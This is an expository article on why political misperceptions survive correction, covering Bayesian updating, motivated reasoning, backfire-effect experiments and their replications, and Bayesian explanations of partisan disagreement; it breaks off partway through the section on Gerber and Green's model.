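# Why political misperceptions resist correction: motivated reasoning, Bayesian updating and the evidence from political behaviour research

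## Political misperceptions and what Bayes' rule asks of a corrected reader

A political misperception is a belief about a political fact that is false or that the best available evidence does not support. Two well-known American examples are the beliefs that US troops found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and that Barack Obama is a Muslim. A correction is information, such as a newspaper fact-check or an official report, that a particular claim is false, often with the reason why. Many misperceptions persist for years after they are corrected, and political scientists disagree about the cause. Much of the disagreement is about how much a correction should change a reasonable person's belief. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how new evidence should change a belief.

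The definition covers more than demonstrably false beliefs. In *The Nature and Origins of Misperceptions*, Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler count two beliefs about the weapons in Iraq as misperceptions. The belief that troops found them is demonstrably false. The belief that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before the invasion is harder to refute outright, but the available evidence is against it. The handbook chapter *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020) uses "misinformation" for false messages and "misperception" for false beliefs, since people can also arrive at a false belief by misreading true reports.

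### Beliefs that outlast their corrections

After the 2003 invasion, the American government concluded that Iraq had had no significant weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them, and the press reported this widely. Yet Nyhan's *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* cites a 2015 poll in which 42% of Americans and 51% of Republicans still believed that US troops had found such weapons. His other example is Obama, an avowed Christian who attended church regularly. In 2015, the seventh year of his presidency, 29% of Americans and 43% of Republicans told pollsters that he was a Muslim, and only 39% of Americans called him a Christian.

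These figures look a little less stark in the original polls. The Iraq number comes from *Ignorance, Partisanship Drive False Beliefs about Obama, Iraq*, which Fairleigh Dickinson University's PublicMind released in January 2015 after interviewing 964 adults in December 2014. Interviewers asked whether American forces had found an "active" weapons programme and offered four answers, from "definitely true" to "definitely not true". Only 11% chose "definitely true", while the other 31% said "probably". Among Republicans the split was 14% and 37%. Nearly a third of Democrats also thought the claim at least probably true, so party loyalty cannot fully explain the belief. PublicMind suggested that some respondents were thinking of true reports of old chemical shells, mostly thought to be remnants of a programme that ended after the war of 1991.

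The Obama figure comes from a CNN/ORC telephone poll of September 2015. According to CNN's report, carried by GantNews, 14% of respondents said they did not know his religion and another 11% said he had none. Other polls from around that time offered only "Christian" or "Muslim" as answers, and a larger share of Republicans in those polls picked "Muslim". The choice of answers offered therefore affects the results, and some of these respondents were picking an available option more than reporting a conviction.

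Even so, misperceptions do persist. In the same CNN/ORC poll, 20% of adults said Obama was born outside the United States. An ABC News and Washington Post poll that asked the question in the same way in April 2010 had also found 20%. Obama published his long-form birth certificate between the two polls, in April 2011. On Iraq, the 2019 review article *Partisan Bias in Surveys* notes that the gap between the parties may even have grown in the years after the invasion.

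### Misinformed or merely uninformed

A wrong answer in a survey can come from an uninformed person, who has no belief about the matter and guesses, or from a misinformed person, who firmly holds a wrong belief. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000), in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, argued that researchers had mostly failed to distinguish the two, and that the difference matters a good deal for democratic politics.

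In a telephone survey in Illinois, Kuklinski and his co-authors gave about 300 people a multiple-choice quiz of six facts about welfare and asked how confident they were of each answer. Ninety per cent got welfare's share of the federal budget wrong, and only 3 per cent answered more than half of the six items correctly. On most items, the errors tended to make welfare look larger or more generous than it was. Errors that lean the same way can shift what the public as a whole wants from government, whereas random errors from guessing would presumably cancel out across a large public. Kuklinski and his co-authors also expected misinformed people to resist the facts, unlike uninformed people, who have no existing belief to defend.

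But confidence is hard to measure, and polls seldom ask about it. Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, found that even people who report being 100% certain of falsehoods about climate change, vaccine side effects or the COVID-19 death toll give answers that vary substantially over time. It is therefore unclear how many of PublicMind's 42% were misinformed in the strict sense and how many were guessing. It helps to treat belief as a matter of degree rather than as a yes-or-no answer. A person with no idea whether a claim is true might put its probability near 50%, and a firmly misinformed person might put it at 95% or more.

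### Bayes' rule in odds

The probability that a person gives a claim before meeting some new information is the prior. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 4/5 is 80%. In this form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out among several others, the rule is a single multiplication:

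posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this information if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. It measures how strong the information is as evidence. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the information is equally likely either way, so it is not evidence for or against the claim.

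Suppose a reader thinks a false claim is 80% likely to be true, then sees a correction from a fact-checker who gives the right verdict three times out of four, on true and false claims alike. Such a correction is three times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 3, or a probability of about 57%. A reader who follows Bayes' rule exactly should still think the claim more likely true than false.

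Counting cases shows why. Suppose the reader is 80% confident in each of 100 claims and his confidence is accurate, so 80 are true and 20 are false. The fact-checker wrongly condemns a quarter of the true claims (20) and rightly condemns three quarters of the false ones (15). Of the 35 claims she condemns, 20 are true, or 57%. So a single correction from a decent but fallible source should not turn a confident believer into a disbeliever, and a poll the next day that asked only "true or false?" might show no change.

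Taking logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into an addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

With natural logarithms, the reader starts at 1.39, the correction subtracts 1.10, and he ends at 0.29, which is again 57%. On this scale, a given piece of evidence moves everyone the same distance, wherever they start. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, uses this property to explain what "strength of evidence" means. In percentages, the distance depends on the starting point. A reader who begins at 99% and gives the same correction its full weight ends at 97%, a drop of two points, compared with 23 for the other reader. Someone who compared only the percentages would call the reader who began at 99% stubborn, even though both followed the rule exactly.

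### Caution, bias and backfire

People often don't update fully, and writers on misperceptions tend to call every shortfall "resistance". The word covers at least three different things. Multiplying the log likelihood ratio by a weight, which is 1 for a reader who follows Bayes' rule, makes them easier to separate.

Caution is a weight between 0 and 1 that stays the same whatever the content of the information. If the 80% reader gives the correction a weight of 0.5, he subtracts 0.55 from his log odds instead of 1.10 and ends at about 70%, which is a move in the right direction but not far enough. With a weight of 0, he ignores the correction and stays at 80%.

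A reader is biased if the weight he gives information depends on whether it agrees with his prior belief or with what he would like to be true. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, uses "cautious" and "biased" in much this way, measuring agreement against people's initial beliefs. A biased reader might give full weight to information that agrees and half weight to information that doesn't.

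A correction backfires when the reader gives it negative weight, so that he believes the false claim more strongly than he would have without the correction. In the example, that means any belief above 80%. The term comes from experiments that Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. Later studies have rarely found the effect.

The table shows where four readers, who all start at 80%, end up after the correction, after a supporting message of equal strength (a likelihood ratio of 3), and after both.

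| Reader | Weight on correction | Weight on supporting message | After correction | After supporting message | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 57% | 92% | 80% |
| Cautious | ½ | ½ | 70% | 87% | 80% |
| Biased | ½ | 1 | 70% | 92% | 87% |
| Backfires | −½ | 1 | 87% | 92% | 95% |

After the correction alone, the cautious reader and the biased reader are both at 70%. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish them by showing people only corrections of claims they favour; they also need to show information that supports those claims. The difference matters over time, because two messages of equal strength and opposite direction cancel for the cautious reader, as they should, but leave the biased reader at 87%, more convinced than when he began.

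An opponent who starts at 20% and has the opposite bias falls to 13% after the same two messages. The gap between the two readers has widened from 60 points to about 75, although neither ever moved against the evidence. So partisans can drift apart without any backfire, and the rarity of backfire does not by itself show that people read corrections fairly.

### What a charge of irrationality needs

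To show that a reader fell short of Bayes' rule, a researcher needs the reader's prior, the posterior, and the strength that the reader gives the information. A careful survey can measure the first two by asking for probabilities before and after the correction. The third, the likelihood ratio, is harder to measure because it depends on how probable this particular reader thinks the correction would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Hill writes that unless a study measures or assumes those probabilities, "any pattern of learning can be made consistent with Bayes' Rule".

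The example supports his point. A reader who ends at 70% may have given half weight to a correction he regards as three-to-one evidence, or full weight to one he regards as weaker, with odds of about 1.7 to one, because he thinks the fact-checker is careless. Even a reader who becomes more confident in the claim can be following Bayes' rule correctly, though his opinion of the source may be absurd. If he believes that a certain newspaper is twice as likely to attack a claim when it is true as when it is false, then for him the attack has a likelihood ratio of 2, so his odds go from 4 to 8 and he ends at 89%.

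### Why Bayes' rule is the standard

Bayes' rule is a theorem, but whether people ought to revise their beliefs by it is a separate question. Philosophers have given several arguments that they should, and the best known concerns betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with someone who is 75% confident of a proposition and 30% confident of its denial. She will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so she spends $105 to collect $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they take her willingness to accept it as a sign that her beliefs are inconsistent.

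David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the argument to changes of belief. Suppose the 80% reader knows in advance that a correction would lower his confidence only to 70%. By his present probabilities, $57 is a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true and is cancelled and refunded if no correction appears. He sells that bet to a bookmaker for $57. If the correction appears, he becomes 70% confident and buys the bet back for $70, losing $13 whether or not the claim is true. The bookmaker can add a small side bet on whether a correction will appear, so that the reader loses money even if none does.

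Some philosophers object that being liable to lose money is a practical defect, with little bearing on whether a belief is reasonable, and prefer an argument from accuracy. If degrees of belief are estimates of the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), then for any set that breaks the laws of probability, another set would have been closer to the truth however things turned out. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew have extended this argument, too, to belief updating.

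Bayes' rule does not determine which beliefs a person should start with. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians want further limits, such as spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to, but they have not agreed on what the limits are. This matters for the study of misperceptions because a reader can hold a wild belief about Iraq, trust only the people who share it, update perfectly on every report he sees, and still be wrong years later. In this literature, calling a person "Bayesian" describes how he responds to evidence and does not imply that his beliefs are true or his sources good.

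### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main explanations of why political misperceptions survive correction.

- Partisans discount corrections because they want to reach a particular conclusion, which is the view of Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler; Nyhan (2021), in *Facts and Myths about Misperceptions*, adds that people have little incentive to be right about politics and strong motives to side with their group.
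- Partisans discount corrections because their prior beliefs and their trust in sources make it reasonable to do so, a possibility that Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, showed to be compatible with much of the evidence for partisan bias.
- Corrections do move the people who read them, but the effect fades, politicians and friendly media go on repeating the claim, and the fact-check seldom reaches those who believe it, as Nyhan argues in his article on backfire effects.

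## The case that partisan motives distort the reading of corrections

Party loyalty may affect what people believe as well as how they vote. In *The American Voter* (1960), a founding study of American elections, Angus Campbell and his co-authors argued that identifying with a party raises a "perceptual screen" through which a person tends to see what favours his own side. Larry Bartels and others have since looked for this effect in repeated interviews with the same voters. Experimenters study more narrowly how partisans respond to a single piece of unwelcome information just after reading it. The case that motives distort the reading of corrections rests mostly on these experiments.

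### Accuracy and directional motives

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave this research much of its vocabulary in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished people with an accuracy motive, who want the right answer, from people with a directional motive, who want a particular answer. Those with a directional motive search their memories for facts that support the answer they want and choose whichever rules of inference help. Kunda thought they could reach that answer only if they found reasons that seemed respectable, which they sometimes can't.

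In one of her earlier experiments, which the philosophers Carter and McKenna recount in *Skepticism Motivated*, people read an article saying that caffeine causes serious health problems in women but not in men. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler apply the same idea to politics in their review of misperceptions, with party and ideology in place of caffeine consumption.

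Partisan motives can distort how people read corrections without those people being dishonest. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018), a meta-analysis of partisan bias in liberals and conservatives, concentrates on favouritism that people are generally unaware of. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) likewise think that most people try hard to be fair-minded but often fail.

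### How an uncongenial correction loses its force

Taber and Lodge argue that a political name or topic brings up liking or disliking before the reader consciously registers anything else about it, and that this first feeling directs the thinking that follows. In their example, people like or dislike Hillary Clinton before they recall that she is a senator and a former first lady.

People look harder for faults in information they find uncongenial. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, did more to refute them, and then judged them weaker. People examine congenial arguments much less closely. Looking for faults in an argument is good practice, so readers who do it will feel they have been careful, even though they are mistaken to do it on one side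 only. They can read a balanced set of arguments and finish with more reasons for their own view than they had at the start.

Readers can also judge a source by its conclusion. In a 2011 experiment, the legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, showed members of the public highly credentialed scientists, such as an MIT professor of meteorology with a Harvard doctorate, and asked whether each was an expert on global warming, nuclear waste or gun control. Half the participants read that the scientist considered the risk high, and half that he considered it low. People tended to call him an expert when his position was the usual one among those who shared their outlook. A fact-checker judged this way would lose authority with readers by issuing a correction that conflicted with their outlook.

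The same researchers asked people what most scientists believe. According to Carter and McKenna, 68% of people on the left but only 12% on the right thought most scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming. 37% of people on the right and 20% on the left thought most scientists agreed that nuclear waste can be buried safely. The US National Academy of Sciences has reported a consensus on both points, so many people on each side misjudged expert opinion where it was unwelcome to them.

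In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) describes politically motivated reasoning in terms of Bayes' rule, which specifies how to revise a belief given a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at that ratio. Readers who want the truth estimate the ratio from what they know about how such reports come to be right or wrong. Politically motivated readers instead base it, without realising, on how accepting the report would affect their standing among people who share their values. They may then apply the rule correctly and still reach a belief that depends little on the evidence.

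### Two studies of the death penalty

The classic experiment is about capital punishment. For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one showing lower murder rates where the death penalty was in force and the other showing higher rates. One study compared neighbouring states, and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted the penalty. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so that neither side had the better evidence overall.

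For each study, the student first read a card giving only the result and said how far it had changed his mind. He then read about the method and criticisms of it, rated how well the study was done and how convincing it was, and again reported how far his mind had changed. All the scales ran from −8 to 8. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated this procedure in 2014 with 118 people recruited online, and printed the old results next to their own.

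| Average answer (−8 to 8) | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding that the penalty deters | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding that it does not | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Own change towards the death penalty after both | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

In both years, each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, by between two and four points, and said that reading the two studies had strengthened its original view. Lord and colleagues called the first pattern biased assimilation and the second attitude polarization.

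When the original students had seen only the result cards, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty reported moving towards it after the favourable result and away from it after the unfavourable one. They diverged once they had read the methods and the criticisms, when supporters reported that even the study against their view had made them favour the death penalty more. This fits Kunda's idea that people need material from which to build a justification, which the criticisms supplied. But in 2014 the two sides reported moving apart from the first card onwards, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

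Biased assimilation has held up well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found a substantial amount of it in four studies that used essays on two controversial issues. Polarization has held up less well, because the 1979 experiment measured it by asking people how much their opinions had changed. People who have just declared a firm opinion may not want to admit that something they read shifted it. Researchers can instead ask for the opinion before and after people see the evidence and calculate the difference. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), by Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent, and Guess and Coppock write that no replication using the before-and-after measure has found it.

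Guess and Coppock think the larger flaw is that every student in 1979 read both studies, so there was no comparison group. In their own experiment, the 118 people were one of six groups, with 683 people in all. Each person read two randomly assigned reports, which could be favourable to the death penalty, unfavourable or inconclusive. Belief that the penalty reduces crime was about one point higher, on a seven-point scale, among people who read two favourable reports than among those who read two unfavourable ones. This difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents. Support for the penalty itself also moved in the direction of the evidence, but only by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

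Their estimates fit the motivational view poorly. Among supporters, each unfavourable report lowered belief in deterrence by 0.36 points, while each favourable one raised it by only 0.12. Among opponents, uncongenial reports also had the larger effect, 0.31 against 0.20. People near the end of a scale have little room to move further out, which may fully explain these differences. But the results don't look like those of people giving uncongenial information half the weight. Evidently people can give a study a low rating and still change their beliefs in response to it, so the ratings in the 1979 experiment are poor evidence about what happened to the students' beliefs.

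### Arguments about guns and affirmative action

Taber and Lodge blamed the failed replications on materials too dry to stir feeling and on single-question measures, which left people with extreme views no room to become more extreme. They ran two experiments of their own, with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University. They used arguments from real interest groups and party platforms, and measured opinions before and after with a set of six questions.

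In the first task, students could open eight of 16 arguments hidden on a computer screen, all about either gun control or affirmative action. Each argument was labelled with its source, such as the Republican Party or Citizens Against Handguns. In the second task, they switched issues and rated the strength of four arguments on each side from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, they also wrote down their thoughts about some of the arguments. The researchers told everyone to be even-handed and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students, which should have strengthened the accuracy motive.

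The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, although the arguments had been about equally strong on average in these and earlier test samples. When they could choose what to read, they tended to open arguments from sources they agreed with. They argued against points that opposed their views and accepted supporting ones without challenge. Their opinions became more extreme between the first and second measurements, especially among those who felt strongly and knew a lot about politics, though researchers dispute whether political knowledge worsens bias in general.

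Taber and Lodge measured opinions before and after, which answers the objection about self-reports. The other objection still applies, because all the students worked through balanced material and no comparison group read something else or nothing. An argument for gun control also differs from a correction because it is meant to change opinions about policy, and a person can reasonably resist that because of their values while accepting every fact in the argument.

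### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler expected people to treat factual claims much as they treat political opinions. *When Corrections Fail* (2010) reports experiments they ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Students read a mock news article in which a politician made a misleading claim about a current controversy. Some, chosen at random, read a version that went on to correct the claim. All the students then rated their agreement with the claim on a five-point scale.

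The first article, attributed to the Associated Press, described an October 2004 campaign speech by George W. Bush and quoted his real words about the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The corrected version added that the official inquiry, the Duelfer Report, had found no stockpiles of such weapons. Students then had to agree or disagree that Iraq had the weapons but Saddam hid or destroyed them before American forces arrived.

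Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the uncorrected article agreed with this statement, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among the other 97 students, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' response a backfire effect. They reasoned that a person who argues hard enough against unwelcome information can end up with more arguments for his own view than he had before.

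Correcting a second claim, that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, also backfired. Among the 60 conservatives, 36% of those who saw no correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who saw one. Among everyone else, the figures were 31% and 28%. But when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006, with a simpler article and a simpler question, the correction worked on conservatives, except for the eight students who called Iraq the country's most important problem. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the Bush administration had by then moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, so conservatives had less to defend.

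They also tested a claim congenial to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. The correction reduced belief among centrists and conservatives and had no clear effect on liberals. The abstract counts four experiments, but Nyhan later counted five, saying that corrections backfired in two and, in three, most helped the people who found them congenial. The fifth is presumably the one mentioned in a footnote to the original article, on a claim by the film-maker Michael Moore about the war in Afghanistan, which produced no significant results of interest.

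Distrust of the press could explain the conservatives' response, since even a Bayesian reader can become more confident of a claim when a deeply distrusted newspaper attacks it. Nyhan and Reifler did not allow for this when they argued that someone who distrusts a newspaper should ignore it and keep the same view. Their second round gave them a better argument against the distrust explanation. They randomly labelled the articles as coming from the *New York Times* or Fox News and found that the label made no detectable difference, though they conceded that a name at the top of a page may have been too faint a cue.

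Journalists and other researchers enthusiastically took up the backfire effect and often treated it as the normal response to a correction, which the two authors had never claimed. Only 33 conservatives were divided between two versions of an article, so each student accounted for several percentage points of their group's result.

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then tested for backfire on a far larger scale. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, choosing polarized topics where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that caused it. Poynter (2016) reported that an early draft, which covered 8,100 people and 36 issues, had found one instance. It again involved the claim about Iraq's weapons, and the effect disappeared when the researchers simplified the wording. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive*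 (2018), corrections had a statistically significant effect in the right direction on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

Guess and Coppock reached a similar result with evidence and arguments about policy. Besides the death penalty experiment, they showed research findings on gun control to a national sample of 2,122 Americans, days after the June 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. They also showed videos about the minimum wage to 1,170 people online. Across the three experiments, 23 of their 24 estimates for supporters and opponents were in the direction of the evidence. They acknowledge that averages can hide a few people who move the other way, but when they estimated an effect for each participant, they found nobody who had clearly done so.

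Nyhan has since accepted that backfire is extremely rare. He and Reifler worked with the team that ran a large replication to test a correction of a statement Donald Trump made about crime. The correction reduced misperceptions among supporters of both presidential candidates.

### What is left of the motivational view

Even if corrections don't backfire, partisan motives could still make them less persuasive to people who dislike them than to people who welcome them. The stem cell result fits this pattern, and Wood and Porter's result fits it weakly. *Is there a “backfire effect”?*, by Collins, quotes an account of their study that says people gave "a bit more credence" to corrections that fitted their beliefs. Moderates also responded on more issues than either liberals or conservatives did, which supports the same explanation if moderates have less at stake. However, the number of statistically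 significant results also depends on how many people are in each group.

Guess and Coppock's estimates don't fit so well. Evidence that stricter gun laws fail cut support for such laws by seven or eight percentage points among people who had favoured them, and hardly changed it among those already opposed. More than nine in ten of the first group supported stricter laws when they saw no evidence, so again support had more room to fall on one side than on the other.

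The amount of unwelcome information may also matter, and one fact-check in one news article supplies only a little. Nyhan and Reifler, citing earlier psychologists, expected people to give in when such information is plentiful or clear enough. David Redlawsk and his colleagues looked for this tipping point by varying how much unwelcome information people received. Guess and Coppock read the results as showing that small amounts had no effect distinguishable from zero, while large amounts moved people in the right direction.

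Partisan motives may also distort how people interpret a fact after they have accepted it. Nyhan points to studies in which people updated their factual beliefs and then interpreted the new facts to suit their side, for example by shifting the blame for them or doubting their source. Such motives could keep political opinions from changing, but they would do little to explain why 42% of Americans thought that troops had found weapons in Iraq.

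The liberals' response to the stem cell correction suggests that conservatives are not especially dogmatic, although for a time the original experiments seemed to support that idea because all the backfire came from conservatives. Ditto et al. also found bias on both sides. A more basic difficulty is that people who dislike a correction usually believed the claim more firmly beforehand and trusted the source less, so a smaller response from them need not come from a motive at all.

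### Belief as a badge of loyalty

Kahan argues that most people benefit from reasoning in this way and lose nothing by it. An ordinary citizen's beliefs about climate change or concealed handguns have no meaningful effect on the climate, crime or the law. But once a position on such an issue has become a sign of group membership, departing from it can damage his standing with friends, family and congregation, and he may lose people he depends on. Kahan concludes that politically motivated reasoning can be "perfectly rational" for the individual, even though the public as a whole ends up quarrelling about facts that evidence could settle.

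Kahan's theory requires people to actually hold the beliefs that keep them in good standing with their friends, but a person could profess those beliefs while privately believing something else. Kahan holds that such beliefs reliably evoke the feelings that convey loyalty, which may be hard to fake. Someone who finds this unconvincing could accept his entire account of incentives and still conclude that people misreport their beliefs but don't distort their reading of the evidence.

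The theory also differs from ordinary confirmation bias, in which a reader judges new information by whether it fits what he already believes. The two are easy to confuse because loyalty to a group usually shaped the old belief as well. Kahan proposes to tell them apart by changing what a piece of evidence means for the group without changing the evidence itself. He and his colleagues had some participants read about geoengineering, technical remedies that might make limits on industrial emissions unnecessary, before judging evidence of global warming. Those with strong free-market sympathies rated the evidence as stronger than did similar people who had instead read about the need for tighter emission limits, while those with the opposite sympathies rated it as weaker than their counterparts did.

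In another experiment, Kahan and his colleagues showed people a film of a street protest, telling some that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they were campaigning for gay rights. Viewers who were told the same cause but held opposing values disagreed about matters of fact, such as whether the demonstrators had blocked people's way or screamed in their faces. *When Beliefs Yield*, a psychological study, likewise found that the wish to maintain an identity accounted for part of biased assimilation and resistance to persuasion.

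Of Kahan's two results, the geoengineering one is stronger evidence of partisan motives, because it is hard to see why a reader's prior belief about warming would make the same evidence look stronger after he has heard of a new remedy. The film result is less clear, because a viewer who already thinks that anti-abortion protesters are aggressive has a reason, good or bad, to see an ambiguous shove as aggression. There is also some evidence that people reason differently at work. Carter and McKenna note a study by Kahan and others in which politics did not affect how experts assessed evidence within their own field. This is roughly what we would expect if bias grows where mistakes have no consequences for the person making them, although training could also explain it.

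### A trade-off between accuracy and desire

Andrew Little, Keith Schnakenberg and Ian Turner formalized the idea in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (2022). In their model, a voter wants his belief about how good a politician is to be both accurate and pleasant, and he settles on the best compromise. The model implies "divergence", where voters with different wishes hold different beliefs even when they have the same information, and "desensitization", where beliefs respond less to the politician's performance than they should.

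A simplified version, with different functions from theirs, shows where the two effects come from. Let *e* be the probability that the evidence supports, in per cent, and *d* the one that the voter would like to be right. Suppose that holding a belief *b* costs him (*b* − *e*)² in accuracy and *w*(*b* − *d*)² in discomfort, where *w* measures how much comfort matters to him. The belief with the lowest total cost is

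*b* = (*e* + *wd*) / (1 + *w*)

which is a weighted average of the evidence and the wish. Take two partisans with *w* = ⅓, one who would like a claim to be 90% likely and one who would like it to be 10% likely. When the evidence supports 50%, they believe 60% and 40%, and the gap between them is divergence. Now a correction arrives that should lower the probability to 30%. The first partisan falls to 45% and the second to 25%. Each has moved 15 points where the evidence called for 20, and the missing five are desensitization.

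The second effect depends on how a partisan's comfort changes as his belief grows stronger. If every extra point of belief adds the same amount of comfort, without limit, his belief stays a fixed distance above the level the evidence supports and moves by the same amount when that level changes.

In this example, the correction moves both partisans equally, although it pleases one and displeases the other. Motives keep the two apart and slow them both down, but a researcher who looked only for a smaller response from the displeased partisan would not find one and might conclude that motives were absent. The parallel movement that Guess and Coppock often found therefore doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, and apparent caution may be motivated. This flexibility makes the theory harder to test, and Little and his co-authors themselves show that voters who follow Bayes' rule but differ in their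 preferences or information could behave the same way.

They also generally find that desensitization is the more harmful effect for democracy. Voters who hardly respond to a politician's performance give him little reason to perform well, whereas committed partisans who disagree with each other may not change the outcome much.

### Whether such beliefs are justified

People usually complain about motivated reasoning when it leads to a false belief. Carter and McKenna ask what is wrong with it when the belief is true. They imagine Tim, an impressionable student whose family accepts climate science and disapproves of anyone who denies it. Tim has heard the good evidence and believes that humans are warming the planet. But he accepts the evidence because the people around him approve of it, and in a different family he would have rejected it just as readily.

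Carter and McKenna's diagnosis uses a standard distinction in the theory of knowledge between having good reasons for a belief and properly basing the belief on them. Tim has good reasons and in a way bases his belief on them, but their being good has little to do with why he believes. Carter and McKenna illustrate this with Rae, who irrationally trusts only French mapmakers. She dismisses a piece of geographical evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same evidence when she finds it in a Frenchman's. Her conclusion is correct and her evidence is sound, yet it seems odd to call her justified. If she isn't justified, then neither is Tim, and by the same reasoning neither is a liberal who accepted the correction about Iraq's weapons because it embarrassed President Bush.

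Carter and McKenna argue that whether Tim's deference on climate science is reasonable depends on why he defers. It is reasonable to trust people because they are likely to know, but sharing their values is no evidence that they do. This is their reply to the objection that Tim is being sensible, since nobody can check climate science alone and deferring to recognised authorities usually works. Trusting people for their values also works badly in practice. Liberals who follow their own side end up agreeing with the scientific consensus on climate change but disagreeing with it on nuclear waste.

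In their last case, Diane believes in climate change because she has reasoned soundly from the evidence. Then she learns from research that motivated reasoning is widespread, that educated people are prone to it and that introspection is a poor guide to one's own motives. She can no longer rule out that she reasons as Tim does. On some theories of justification, taking that doubt seriously is enough to make her belief unjustified, even though she did nothing wrong.

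Carter and McKenna present this as a challenge, not a proof. They grant that real people's beliefs have more complicated causes than Tim's or Diane's, and that a critic could dispute the psychology they rely on, which includes the 1979 death penalty experiment and Taber and Lodge's work with students. Those experiments give good reason to think that people judge arguments by their conclusions, but much less reason to think that people then remain unmoved by the arguments they rate as weak. This somewhat weakens the challenge to Diane's beliefs.

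## The case that partisan disagreement can come from Bayesian reasoning

People in the death penalty experiments looked biased in how they rated the studies, but much less so in how their beliefs changed. In 1999, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green used this difference to raise a general objection to the "perceptual screen" of *The American Voter* and the decades of research that had built on it. They argued that most studies of biased political learning are either inconclusive or report what unbiased learners would also do if they began with different beliefs, wanted different things from government or trusted different sources. They did not claim that voters are well informed. Larry Bartels and later John Bullock took up the argument, which came to focus on what Bayes' rule predicts when opposed partisans experience the same events.

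### Bayes' rule for matters of degree

The odds form of Bayes' rule suits a claim that is either true or false. How corrupt a politician is, or how well a president has run the economy, is a matter of degree. For such questions, Gerber and Green represent a voter's belief by a bell curve. The middle of the curve is her best guess, and its variance measures how unsure she is. New information is a noisy reading of the truth with a variance of its own, small for a thorough investigation and large for a rumour. Bayes' rule then gives

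new guess = old guess + *w* × (message − old guess)

*w* = variance of her belief / (variance of her belief + variance of the message)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. A voter gives a message a large weight if she is unsure of her own view or thinks the message is precise.

In this model, a difference in how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same news is evidence of bias only if they were equally sure beforehand and thought the source equally credible. Different opinions of a politician are not evidence of bias, because they reflect tastes as well as beliefs. Gerber and Green compare such opinions to students' reviews of a dormitory lunch. If half the students dislike Mexican food, mixed reviews of the tacos are not evidence of biased perception. The test is whether both halves notice when a much better cook makes the same dish.

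### Weak evidence that still persuades

Gerber and Green imagine a manager who has reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen of his colleagues and concluded that he is doing a bad job. Another colleague then tells her that the employee is very capable. She has no reason to think this colleague is less reliable than the others, but she can sensibly conclude that the colleague is a poor judge or saw the employee on a good day.

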